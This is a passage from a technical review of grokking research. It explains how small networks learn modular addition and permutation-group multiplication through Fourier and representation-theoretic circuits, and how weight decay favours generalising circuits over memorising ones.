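A decoder can also merge sums without ignoring any dimension. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network for addition modulo 11, whose two-dimensional embeddings form a circle. They coloured each point of the plane by the answer the decoder gave there, and the colours formed wedges. Two points in the same wedge may be far apart by the usual distance but close in terms of the decoder's output, since it gives both the same answer. They suggest that embeddings that form no parallelograms under the usual distance might form them under a distance defined by the decoder.

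The geometry can be worked out exactly if the embeddings are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of two embeddings, which is half their sum, is then

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j}{2} = \cos\frac{\pi(i-j)}{11}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(i+j)}{11},\ \sin\frac{\pi(i+j)}{11}\right).$$

The bracket gives a direction that depends only on $i + j$, and the factor in front gives the distance from the centre. For example, six pairs have the answer 4. The midpoints of (2,2), (1,3) and (0,4) lie on one ray from the centre, at distances of 1, 0.84 and 0.42. The midpoints of (7,8), (6,9) and (5,10) lie on the opposite ray, at 0.96, 0.65 and 0.14. No two of these six midpoints coincide, and the same is true for every other answer. So all 165 equalities the task requires fail, RQI is 0, and predicted accuracy is no higher than the training fraction.

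A decoder can get all 66 pairs right by cutting the disc into 22 equal slices and giving opposite slices the same answer. Each slice contains three pairs, so one training pair is enough to label the slice and determine the answer for the other two. This mechanism generalises, and one of the algorithms that researchers have since found inside trained networks has a similar geometry. The embeddings are as well organised as they could be for the task, but RQI does not detect this because it measures only one kind of organisation.

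### Embeddings that never change

If a decoder can select and recombine dimensions, a network might generalise without learning its embeddings. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested this on arithmetic modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They froze a one-layer transformer's embeddings at random values and trained everything else. The network still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. The weights of its unembedding, the readout layer, came to vary with the answer in waves of particular frequencies, much as they do when the embeddings can learn.

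Under Liu and colleagues' measure, this is close to the largest excess possible. Random embeddings satisfy no equalities, so predicted accuracy would be about 0.51 with 30% of the table used for training and mirror images counted as one pair. The accuracy of a network that has grokked is close to 1. The measure was made for networks that add their embeddings, so the comparison is only rough for a transformer.

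The dimension of the embeddings helps explain this result. They had 128 dimensions, and 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix can move them to any positions, including a circle. The transformer's first trainable matrices can do this, and in effect they become the embeddings. Learned structure still matters on this account, but it can form one step after the point where RQI measures it. A linear map can't rearrange one-dimensional embeddings in this way, because it can only stretch or flip a line. That may help explain why predicted accuracy was so close to true accuracy in Liu and colleagues' one-dimensional experiments.

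Other researchers have reported worse results with frozen embeddings. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) found that freezing the embeddings of a small fully connected network suppressed grokking on addition modulo 53, though they mention this in only one sentence and show no learning curve. AlquBoj and colleagues found that frozen embeddings made their networks converge slowly.

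| Network | Symbols | Pairs used for training | Weight decay | Result with frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 97 | 30% | 1 | Grokking |
| Fully connected, 256 hidden units | 53 | 50% | 1 | Grokking suppressed |
| Fully connected, 128-dimensional embeddings | 97 | 30% | 0.001 | Slow convergence |

Lack of data cannot explain the conflict, since the transformer grokked from a smaller share of its table than Salah and Yevick used. Limited flexibility, which AlquBoj and colleagues blame for the slow convergence, cannot be quite the right explanation either. As long as the frozen vectors are linearly independent, the next layer can compensate for any arrangement of them, so the network can compute the same functions as before. Salah and Yevick do not say how many dimensions their embeddings have. With fewer than 53, their network might have lost the ability to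 compute some functions.

Architecture is a better explanation. Furuta and colleagues used no positional embeddings, so their transformer applies largely the same matrices to both operands, and what it learns about a symbol on the left also helps on the right. A fully connected network that receives the two embeddings side by side has separate weights for each position. Trainable embeddings connect the positions because each symbol has one vector used in both. Freezing the embeddings removes this connection, so the network has to learn the structure separately for each position.

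Training time probably also matters. Furuta and colleagues allowed up to 300,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Salah and Yevick used a learning rate of 0.0003, and their network with trainable embeddings had generalised after about 1,500 passes through the data. If they judged the frozen network over a similar period, a long delay would have looked like a failure to generalise. The slow convergence of AlquBoj and colleagues' networks makes such a delay more likely, but only a longer run of Salah and Yevick's frozen network could show whether it eventually generalises.

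Another comparison suggests that a fully connected network can generalise from unstructured inputs. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes networks trained on addition modulo 113 with several kinds of embedding. One-hot embeddings, which give every symbol its own coordinate and so contain no arithmetic structure, led to clear grokking. With Fourier embeddings, which encode the periodic structure of the task, the network fit the training set and generalised perfectly at the same time. Good embeddings therefore removed the delay, but generalisation did not require them. The structure also has to suit the task. Binary embeddings smoothed the transition for modular addition but not for multiplication. Furuta and colleagues found that frozen embeddings from a network that had grokked multiplication made addition harder to learn, whereas random ones did not prevent the network from learning it.

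The reverse experiment freezes most of the decoder. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes two-layer transformers in which only the embeddings and the unembedding were trained, while the inner layers kept their random initial weights. These networks reached perfect test accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks, consistently across ten initialisations, and sometimes outperformed fully trained recurrent networks. Their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained transformers.

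So most of a decoder need not be trained either, as long as the embeddings can adapt to it. But training only the embeddings or only the unembedding was usually not enough. In these networks, well-arranged inputs still needed an output layer that could use them. The experiments measured the accuracy that a network can reach, so they do not show whether a random decoder shortens or lengthens the grokking delay.

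### A bilinear measure across layers

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) developed a broader measure in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* that covers both the input and output ends of the network. They studied algebras, which are sets of vectors with a multiplication that is linear in each factor. Their main example is the complex numbers with coefficients modulo 7. There are 49 of these, so the multiplication table has 2,401 products.

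The measure asks whether the network's own features multiply in the same way. For a given layer, let $\mathbf{g}(u)$ be the features for $u$ as the left factor and $\mathbf{h}(v)$ the features for $v$ as the right factor. Let $\mathbf{f}(w)$ be the vector of weights that the final layer uses for the answer $w$. Notsawo and colleagues look for coefficients $W_{ijk}$ such that

$$\hat{f}_k(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ijk}\, g_i(u)\, h_j(v)$$

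comes as close as possible to $f_k(u \times v)$ for every product in the table. They find the coefficients by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. The score is the average cosine similarity between $\hat{\mathbf{f}}(u,v)$ and $\mathbf{f}(u \times v)$, which is 1 if the two vectors always point in the same direction.

With enough coefficients, such a fit would succeed for any features. To prevent this, Notsawo and colleagues first reduce the features to a few principal components. In their fully connected network, they keep 16 components for each factor, which gives 256 combinations to fit 2,401 products. Even so, unrelated features would score roughly $\sqrt{256/2401} \approx 0.33$, so a moderate score is not evidence of structure.

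In their experiments, the score stayed relatively low while the network memorised, then rose sharply as it grokked. They also compared the score with test accuracy across layers, training steps and training fractions. Test accuracy rose with the score when training data were scarce, but they make no such claim for larger training sets. They infer that the features directly help the network to generalise, which their evidence does not establish. The score and test accuracy both increase during training, and the fit includes the held-out products, so a network may score higher because it has just learned to answer those products correctly.

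The score also detected structure outside the embeddings. In the transformer, the score at the embedding layer stayed almost constant while test accuracy improved. Notsawo and colleagues think this is because their transformer used the same vectors for its embeddings and its unembedding. The network generalised without the measured structure appearing in its embeddings, although they note that some other structure, such as a low-rank arrangement, may have formed there.

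RQI and the bilinear score can disagree completely. For embeddings on a circle, the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for the sine express the position of the answer as a bilinear function of the two inputs. If the final layer's vectors lie on the same circle, the score is 1 where RQI is 0. For ordinary addition with $\mathbf{E}_k = k$, RQI is 1, but the only product available is $i \times j$. This is 0 for the pair (0,3) and 2 for (1,2), although both have the answer 3, so the bilinear fit fails unless the features also include a constant. The bilinear score copes well with irrelevant dimensions, because the fit can give them coefficients of zero. It could still miss the useful ones if they vary so little that they do not make it into the leading components.

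### How much of the excess would disappear

Liu and colleagues left for future work a version of RQI that accounts for the decoder. It could compare two inputs after the decoder's first layer instead of before it. Predicted accuracy would then count every held-out pair that the first layer maps to the same point as a training pair with the same answer. In the two-coordinate example, a first layer that uses only the first coordinate would raise predicted accuracy from 0.7 to 1 and remove the whole excess. Comparing inputs after the first layer would also remove most of the excess caused by an overly strict tolerance, as long as the layer shrinks small differences.

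The comparison could also come after the second or third layer. Inputs that coincide at one layer coincide at all later ones, so the number of exact equalities never falls from one layer to the next. The layer at which predicted accuracy jumps would show where the decoder merges inputs. The slices of the circle, for instance, might not merge until near the end.

The measure explains less the deeper in the decoder it is applied. At the output, two inputs are equal if the network gives them the same answer. A held-out pair then counts as predicted if it receives the same answer as a training pair with the same label, which means that the network gets it right. Predicted accuracy would match true accuracy almost by definition, and even lucky guesses would count as structure. A decoder-aware measure is informative only if it is applied early enough that its predictions could still be wrong.

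The multiplication table of $S_3$ is too small for the bilinear score, which would otherwise be a natural alternative because each entry of a matrix product is a bilinear function of the two matrices. Two 3 × 3 matrices give 81 combinations of entries, enough to fit all 36 products perfectly whatever the network has learned. Even with four components per matrix, unrelated features would score about 0.67. On $S_5$, which has 14,400 products, unrelated features would score below 0.08 with the same 81 combinations, although matrices that small may not be able to represent the group.

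A comparison after the first layer would still be possible on $S_3$, with guessing as a baseline for the remaining excess. Suppose a network has fitted half of the table and has a true accuracy of 0.95. If its predicted accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8 once the measure ignores the directions that the first layer does not read, those unused dimensions would account for 0.3 of the 0.45 excess. Guessing uniformly among the six elements on the remaining pairs would add about 0.03. The other 0.12 would have to come from merging deeper in the decoder or from partial knowledge of the table.

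## Circuits that compute the answer

Measures such as the bilinear score can show where structure appears in a network, but not how the network turns two symbols into an answer. In small networks, researchers can work this out from the weights. They look for circuits, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, then remove or replace them to check that the network depends on them.

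In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. It grokked after about 10,000 steps.

### Addition as rotation

The circuit arranges the symbols around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two symbols by adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the wrap-around in modular addition needs no extra step.

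Each symbol sits $k$ places further round the circle than the one before it, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the computation is as follows.

1. The embeddings supply the coordinates of each symbol's point on the circle, $x_a = \cos(w_k a)$ and $y_a = \sin(w_k a)$ for $a$, and likewise $x_b$ and $y_b$ for $b$.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values and combine the products, following the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles, to find the point for $a + b$:

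$$x_{a+b} = x_a x_b - y_a y_b,$$
$$y_{a+b} = x_a y_b + y_a x_b.$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the readout computes

$$x_{a+b}\,x_c + y_{a+b}\,y_c = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This takes only a weighted sum, because $x_c$ and $y_c$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store.

4. The readout adds the results for several frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$, so the logit of $c$ is

$$f_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

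Every cosine in this sum equals 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer, the cosines for different frequencies differ and partly cancel.

If $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the embeddings of 3 and 6 are $(-0.901, 0.434)$ and $(0.623, -0.782)$. The first identity gives $-0.562 + 0.339 = -0.223$ and the second gives $0.975$. These are the coordinates of the symbol 2. The table shows the logits when every frequency has a strength of 1.

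| Frequencies | $c = 2$ | $c = 1, 3$ | $c = 0, 4$ | $c = 5, 6$ | Margin over the nearest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.377 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | 1.599 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

A single frequency is enough to make the right answer score highest, but only by a small margin. This margin shrinks as the number of symbols grows, because neighbours on the circle move closer together. For $p = 113$, it is 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which would give a margin of about 2.4 if they had equal strength.

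Several checks support their reading. The formula for $f_c$, with one fitted strength per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. When they replaced the logits with the formula, the held-out loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out was slightly hurting performance. Each frequency reaches the readout through two directions in the hidden layer, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Removing all ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. However, 79 of the 512 hidden neurons did not closely follow a single frequency.

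The circuit also appears outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. It links the frequencies to the network's accuracy by intervening on the weights.

### A gradual circuit and a sudden rise

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They wrote the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and defined two measures.

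- Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the waves in $a + b$ at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circuit by itself gives the right answers.
- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and counts only the training pairs. It is low if the network can fit its training set without the circuit.

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
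|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss was flat too, so neither of the usual curves changed. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on the circuit, even for pairs it had already memorised. The sum of squared weights fell slowly in this phase and sharply during cleanup, when the network lost the rest of its memorised solution.

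A sudden rise in accuracy therefore does not require sudden learning. Suppose that, in the example with seven symbols, the circuit contributes a margin of $3.5\alpha$, and leftovers from memorisation put a wrong answer 7 points ahead on a held-out pair. The network gets this pair wrong until $\alpha$ reaches 2, so the circuit can grow to 95% of the strength it needs without changing the answer. If the leftovers are about equally strong on most held-out pairs, most of the answers will change at about the same time. They will change sooner if the leftovers shrink while the circuit grows.

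Kumar and Sankaranarayanan saw a similar build-up in the 20 networks they trained on arithmetic modulo 31. They measured the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on $a + b$. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while the training loss was nearly flat. It would be only 0.4 even in the ideal solution for a related kind of network, because multiplying waves in $a$ and $b$ also produces waves in $a - b$, $2a$ and $2b$.

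Computing restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which become known only after the network has generalised. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen.

### One circle, two computations

Networks that learn circular embeddings can still compute the answer in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that both learned circular embeddings for addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, while the other had constant attention, which can only add them. They concluded that the first network used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock, and that the second used a different one, which they named the pizza.

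The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings. It is a trained version of the sliced disc from the earlier example with 11 symbols, where pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The decoder has to treat opposite directions alike, and absolute values do this. They are easy to build from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which is never off by more than about 0.17, then doubles the angle. The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

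$$f_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad f_c^{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks the pizza algorithm's margin for pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. In the example with $p = 7$, the pair (3,6) has a factor of 0.223 at frequency 1, which reduces the margin from 0.377 to 0.084. The pair (1,1) has the same answer but keeps the full margin. Using more frequencies also helps here, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the margin for (3,6) is 1.52.

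Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in the network with constant attention. Its accuracy was 32.8% when they cut its embeddings down to a single circle and 91.4% with three circles. The network with ordinary attention was right every time with three circles. Two networks with the same kind of embeddings can therefore make different errors when some of the embedding structure is missing, and a measure based only on the embeddings would miss this difference.

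Many of their networks had no such circle. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The embeddings of some others formed lines or more complicated curves, and it remains unclear how these networks compute their answers.

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the input to each hidden neuron across hundreds of trained networks. This input is close to

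$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are phases that training sets for each neuron. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, all the neurons of one frequency together receive only the midpoint of the embeddings. They found almost exactly this in networks with either kind of attention, including the very clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, where two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side kept the two angles separate.

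This settles what the first hidden layer receives, but the outputs still differ. The logit of the right answer depended on $a - b$ much less in the clock network than in the pizza network. The two networks may start from the same disc and compensate to different degrees for the pairs near its centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table, where grokking is unlikely, so their results describe the finished circuits better than how those circuits form.

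McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the versions have in common. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. If $m$ frequencies chosen at random have equal strength, the right answer is ahead of every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

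$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $p = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, six frequencies are enough, which is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. Doubling the number of symbols adds only about 0.6 to this minimum. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$.

Addition and subtraction may also be a case of similar embeddings with different computations, but the evidence is ambiguous. Furuta and colleagues froze parts of networks that had already grokked one task and used them in networks learning another. Embeddings from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but the inner layers of a subtraction network did not transfer well. Furuta and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms differ. However, the frozen inner layers from subtraction made even subtraction hard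 to relearn, so the poor transfer may have had another cause.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The order in which permutations are combined matters, so adding angles is not enough to combine them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks multiply matrices instead. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of a group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the embeddings hold the matrices for $a$ and $b$, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the logit of $c$ is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of $\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$.

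The group $S_3$ is a small example. Its six elements act as the symmetries of a triangle, and each can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. The trace of this matrix is 2 for the identity, −1 for the two rotations and 0 for the three reflections. The right answer therefore gets a logit of 2, and the five wrong ones get −1 or 0. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and their traces are $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier circuit is a special case. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations, called irreducible, from which all the others can be built. Each one can have its own circuit, as each frequency does in modular addition.

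Chughtai and colleagues examined a network trained on $S_5$ and found traces of two irreducible representations. One is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The other, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the held-out loss by 70%. Other runs used different representations and learned them in a different order. They conclude that the general method is universal but that the specific circuits vary between runs.

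These circuits grew less gradually than those in modular addition. The sign representation appeared suddenly around step 250, and the standard representation did the same around step 50,000. The sign representation alone hardly affects accuracy, since it only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The slow build-up that Nanda and colleagues observed may therefore not be typical of grokking.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* repeats the experiment with the same architecture and gives a different explanation. A coset is a set obtained by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For instance, the permutations of five objects that send 1 to 3 form a coset with 24 members. In these networks, almost every neuron's input from each permutation took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

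Such neurons can combine permutations without multiplying matrices. Applying $\tau$ and then $\sigma$ sends $x$ to $y$ exactly when $\tau$ sends $x$ to the same object that $\sigma$ sends to $y$. Suppose the five objects are labelled 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. One half of the neuron's input is the label of the object that $\sigma$ sends to $y$, and the other half is minus the label of the object that $\tau$ sends $x$ to. The halves therefore sum to zero exactly when the combined permutation sends $x$ to $y$. In the example from the start, $\sigma$ swaps 1 and 2, and $\tau$ sends 1 to 2. For $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, both halves use the label of object 2, so they cancel, and the combined permutation leaves 1 in place. Two ReLU neurons that receive this sum with opposite signs both output zero only when the sum is zero. If either one fires, the combined permutation does not send 1 to 1, and the readout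 can lower the logits of all permutations that do. The 25 choices of $x$ and $y$ together determine the permutation.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. For each of the 25 pairs $(x, y)$, there is a function that equals 1 if a permutation sends $x$ to $y$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, these functions span the same 16-dimensional space as the entries of the standard representation's 4 × 4 matrices. A network with coset neurons would therefore show the standard representation in its embeddings and logits without multiplying matrices. Deciding between the explanations requires looking at how the hidden layer combines its inputs.

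*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) connects the two. It uses finite sets of vectors, called $\rho$-sets, that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. The permutations that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup, and each of its cosets corresponds to one vector of the set.

| Representation of $S_5$ | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest $\rho$-set | Permutations that fix one vector |
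|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| One of the two five-dimensional ones | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 6 |

A neuron that responds to position in a $\rho$-set is constant on cosets and also belongs to a single representation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports the third row's subgroup of 20 permutations in its networks.

### Proved accuracy as a test

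Wu and colleagues also propose judging such explanations by using each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The accuracy on $S_5$ can be found directly by checking all 14,400 pairs, but a proof that takes less work than the full check has to rely on the structure the explanation describes and assume the worst about everything else. If the explanation leaves out something important, the worst case is so bad that the proof guarantees nothing.

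Suppose an explanation of a modular addition network accounts for a margin of 3.5 on every pair of inputs. If the unexplained part of the logits can change the difference between two answers by at most 3, the network must be right every time. If we can only prove a limit of 4, we can't guarantee the answer for any pair, even though the network may never make a mistake.

Wu and colleagues used $\rho$-sets to prove that 45% of their $S_5$ networks were at least 95% accurate, but cosets alone gave no useful bound. This favours $\rho$-sets as the fuller description. It does not refute the coset account, which could be true but too incomplete to support a proof, and $\rho$-sets may also miss something in the other networks.

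### Circuits and excess accuracy

In modular addition, the Fourier circuit can compute every answer from a circle of embeddings whose representation quality index is 0. The same could happen with the 3 × 3 matrices in Liu and colleagues' experiment on $S_3$. Suppose each matrix has the triangle symmetry in a 2 × 2 block, an arbitrary number in the remaining diagonal entry, and zeros elsewhere. Two products with the same answer then agree in the block but usually differ in the last entry. Only 6 of the 90 required equalities hold, those between $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ for permutations that commute. With half of the table used for training, predicted accuracy would average about 0.59. A decoder that takes traces of the block alone would get all 36 products right, exceeding the prediction by 0.41.

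Incomplete circuits would add a smaller excess. A network that had learned only the sign would narrow the six answers of $S_3$ to three, so its guesses on held-out pairs would be right a third of the time instead of a sixth. These are possibilities, because Liu and colleagues did not analyse the decoders of their $S_3$ networks. Such an analysis would show directly which entries the decoders read and whether any of these circuits is present.

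An early measurement could also miss structure that the embeddings develop later. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition typically find that the last layer becomes visibly organised before the embeddings have fully settled.

### How training finds the frequencies

To explain why training would produce a circuit that solves the task, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) characterised the best possible solution in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They studied wide networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, trained on the full table. Among networks of a given size, as measured by a particular norm, those with the largest margin have neurons that each use a single frequency and together cover every frequency. This gives a reason to expect training to end with Fourier features, but does not explain when they appear.

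Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the data instead. They studied a two-layer network with small initial weights and worked out which statistics of the training examples dominate the gradient. For modular addition, these statistics amount to shifting every symbol by a fixed number of places. Fourier waves keep their shape under such shifts, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others. For one neuron and one frequency $r$, let $u_r$ and $v_r$ be the strengths of the wave in the weights for the two inputs, and $w_r$ its strength in the output weights. These are complex numbers, which record a phase as well as a size, and they change as

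$$\dot{u}_r = C\,w_r\bar{v}_r - \lambda u_r, \qquad \dot{v}_r = C\,w_r\bar{u}_r - \lambda v_r, \qquad \dot{w}_r = C\,u_r v_r - \lambda w_r,$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and the bar reverses the phase.

Each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If the phases match and all three strengths equal $x$, the equations reduce to $\dot{x} = Cx^2 - \lambda x$. Without weight decay, the solution is $x(t) = x_0/(1 - Cx_0t)$. With $C = 1$, a frequency that starts at 0.02 reaches 0.2 at time 45, while one that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.018. The ratio between them grows from two to eleven, which explains why a neuron ends up with one dominant frequency. The phases of $u_r$ and $v_r$ also shift until their sum equals the phase of $w_r$, which is necessary for the neuron to favour the answer $a + b$.

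Weight decay adds a threshold to the simplified equation. A strength below $\lambda/C$ shrinks to zero, and a larger one grows. Wang and colleagues tested weight decay on networks trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the networks fitted every label but got no held-out pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, they fitted every label and generalised. With 0.0005, they generalised but no longer fitted the random labels, and with 0.001 they failed to learn.

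This theory covers the start of training, when all the weights are small. In grokking, the network memorises its training set first. After that, its weights are no longer small, and the gradient depends on the examples it fits least well. Its equations can explain why one frequency beats another, but not why the circuit that Nanda and colleagues followed took 8,000 steps to form after memorisation.

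The rule being learned also affects the delay. Notsawo and colleagues found that changing one rule at a time in the multiplication of complex numbers modulo 7 sometimes made the delay much longer or shorter. They also compared many randomly chosen algebras. Networks generalised soonest on those where multiplication is associative, meaning that $(xy)z = x(yz)$, and no element acts as 1. A ready-made matrix circuit does not seem to explain this advantage, because all associative algebras can be written as matrices, and networks learned those with an element acting as 1 no faster than algebras that are not associative.

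Nanda and colleagues attribute the formation of their circuit to weight decay, and their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay, so something else must also be able to lead a network to a general solution rather than a memorised one.

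## Competition between memorising and generalising circuits

A network that has memorised its training set already gives the right answer to every training example, so it is not obvious why further training should replace the memorising circuit with a generalising one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit because that circuit is more efficient, meaning that it needs a smaller weight norm to produce equally large logits. For grokking to occur, the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn, since otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

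### How weight decay divides the work

Larger logits lower the cross-entropy, but they usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits give the same logits on the training set, the cross-entropy depends only on their combined strength, so the penalty determines how much each contributes.

Varma and colleagues worked this out in a small model. Let $w_G$ and $w_M$ be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, and let $P_G$ and $P_M$ be the weight norms they need at strength 1. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength $w$ has norm $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The penalty is then proportional to

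$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa$ is below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total strength uses both circuits, in the ratio

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit gets everything.

They then simulated training with $\kappa = 1.2$ and a memorising circuit that needed twice the norm of the generalising one. The formula gives a final ratio of $2^3 = 8$ in favour of the generalising circuit. To make this circuit slow to learn, they wrote each strength as a product of two trainable numbers. One started at 0 in both circuits, and the other started at 1 in the memorising circuit and at 0.005 in the generalising one. The generalising circuit's strength therefore grew 40,000 times more slowly at first. The simulation produced the usual grokking curves, with the generalising circuit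 growing noticeably only after about 2,500 steps. When both circuits started with the same values, the delay disappeared. When the generalising circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, the held-out loss never fell.

The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but the conditions are built into it. Varma and colleagues leave open the question of why a real generalising circuit should be slower to learn.

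### The critical dataset size

Their argument for why the generalising circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network has fitted its training set, and we add one more example. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer, so it needs no extra weight norm. A memorising circuit almost always gets the new example wrong and needs more weight norm to store it. The weight norm needed for memorising therefore grows with the size of the dataset, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same. With only a handful of examples, memorising should need less norm than the rule. The two norms are equal at an intermediate dataset size, called the critical dataset size $D_{\mathrm{crit}}$.

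Varma and colleagues give no formula for the cost of memorising, but a simple assumption shows what the crossing implies. If each memorised example adds the same amount $c$ to the squared norm, then $P_M^2 = cD$ for a dataset of $D$ examples, and the costs are equal at $D_{\mathrm{crit}} = P_G^2/c$. Substituting this into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\mathrm{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

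With $\kappa = 1.2$ the exponent is 1.5. The generalising circuit is then about a third as strong as the memorising one at half the critical size, 2.8 times as strong at twice the critical size, and 8 times as strong at four times the critical size. The strength of the weight decay does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both penalties equally. The theory requires some weight decay, but the amount should affect only how fast the network reaches the final balance.

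To measure the parameter norm that each circuit needs, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. To get networks that only generalise, they used large training sets and checked that the Fourier circuit produced more than 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the dataset only in the memorising networks. But it varied widely with the random seed, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some generalising ones. A single critical dataset size is therefore an idealisation, even for one task and one architecture.

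### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

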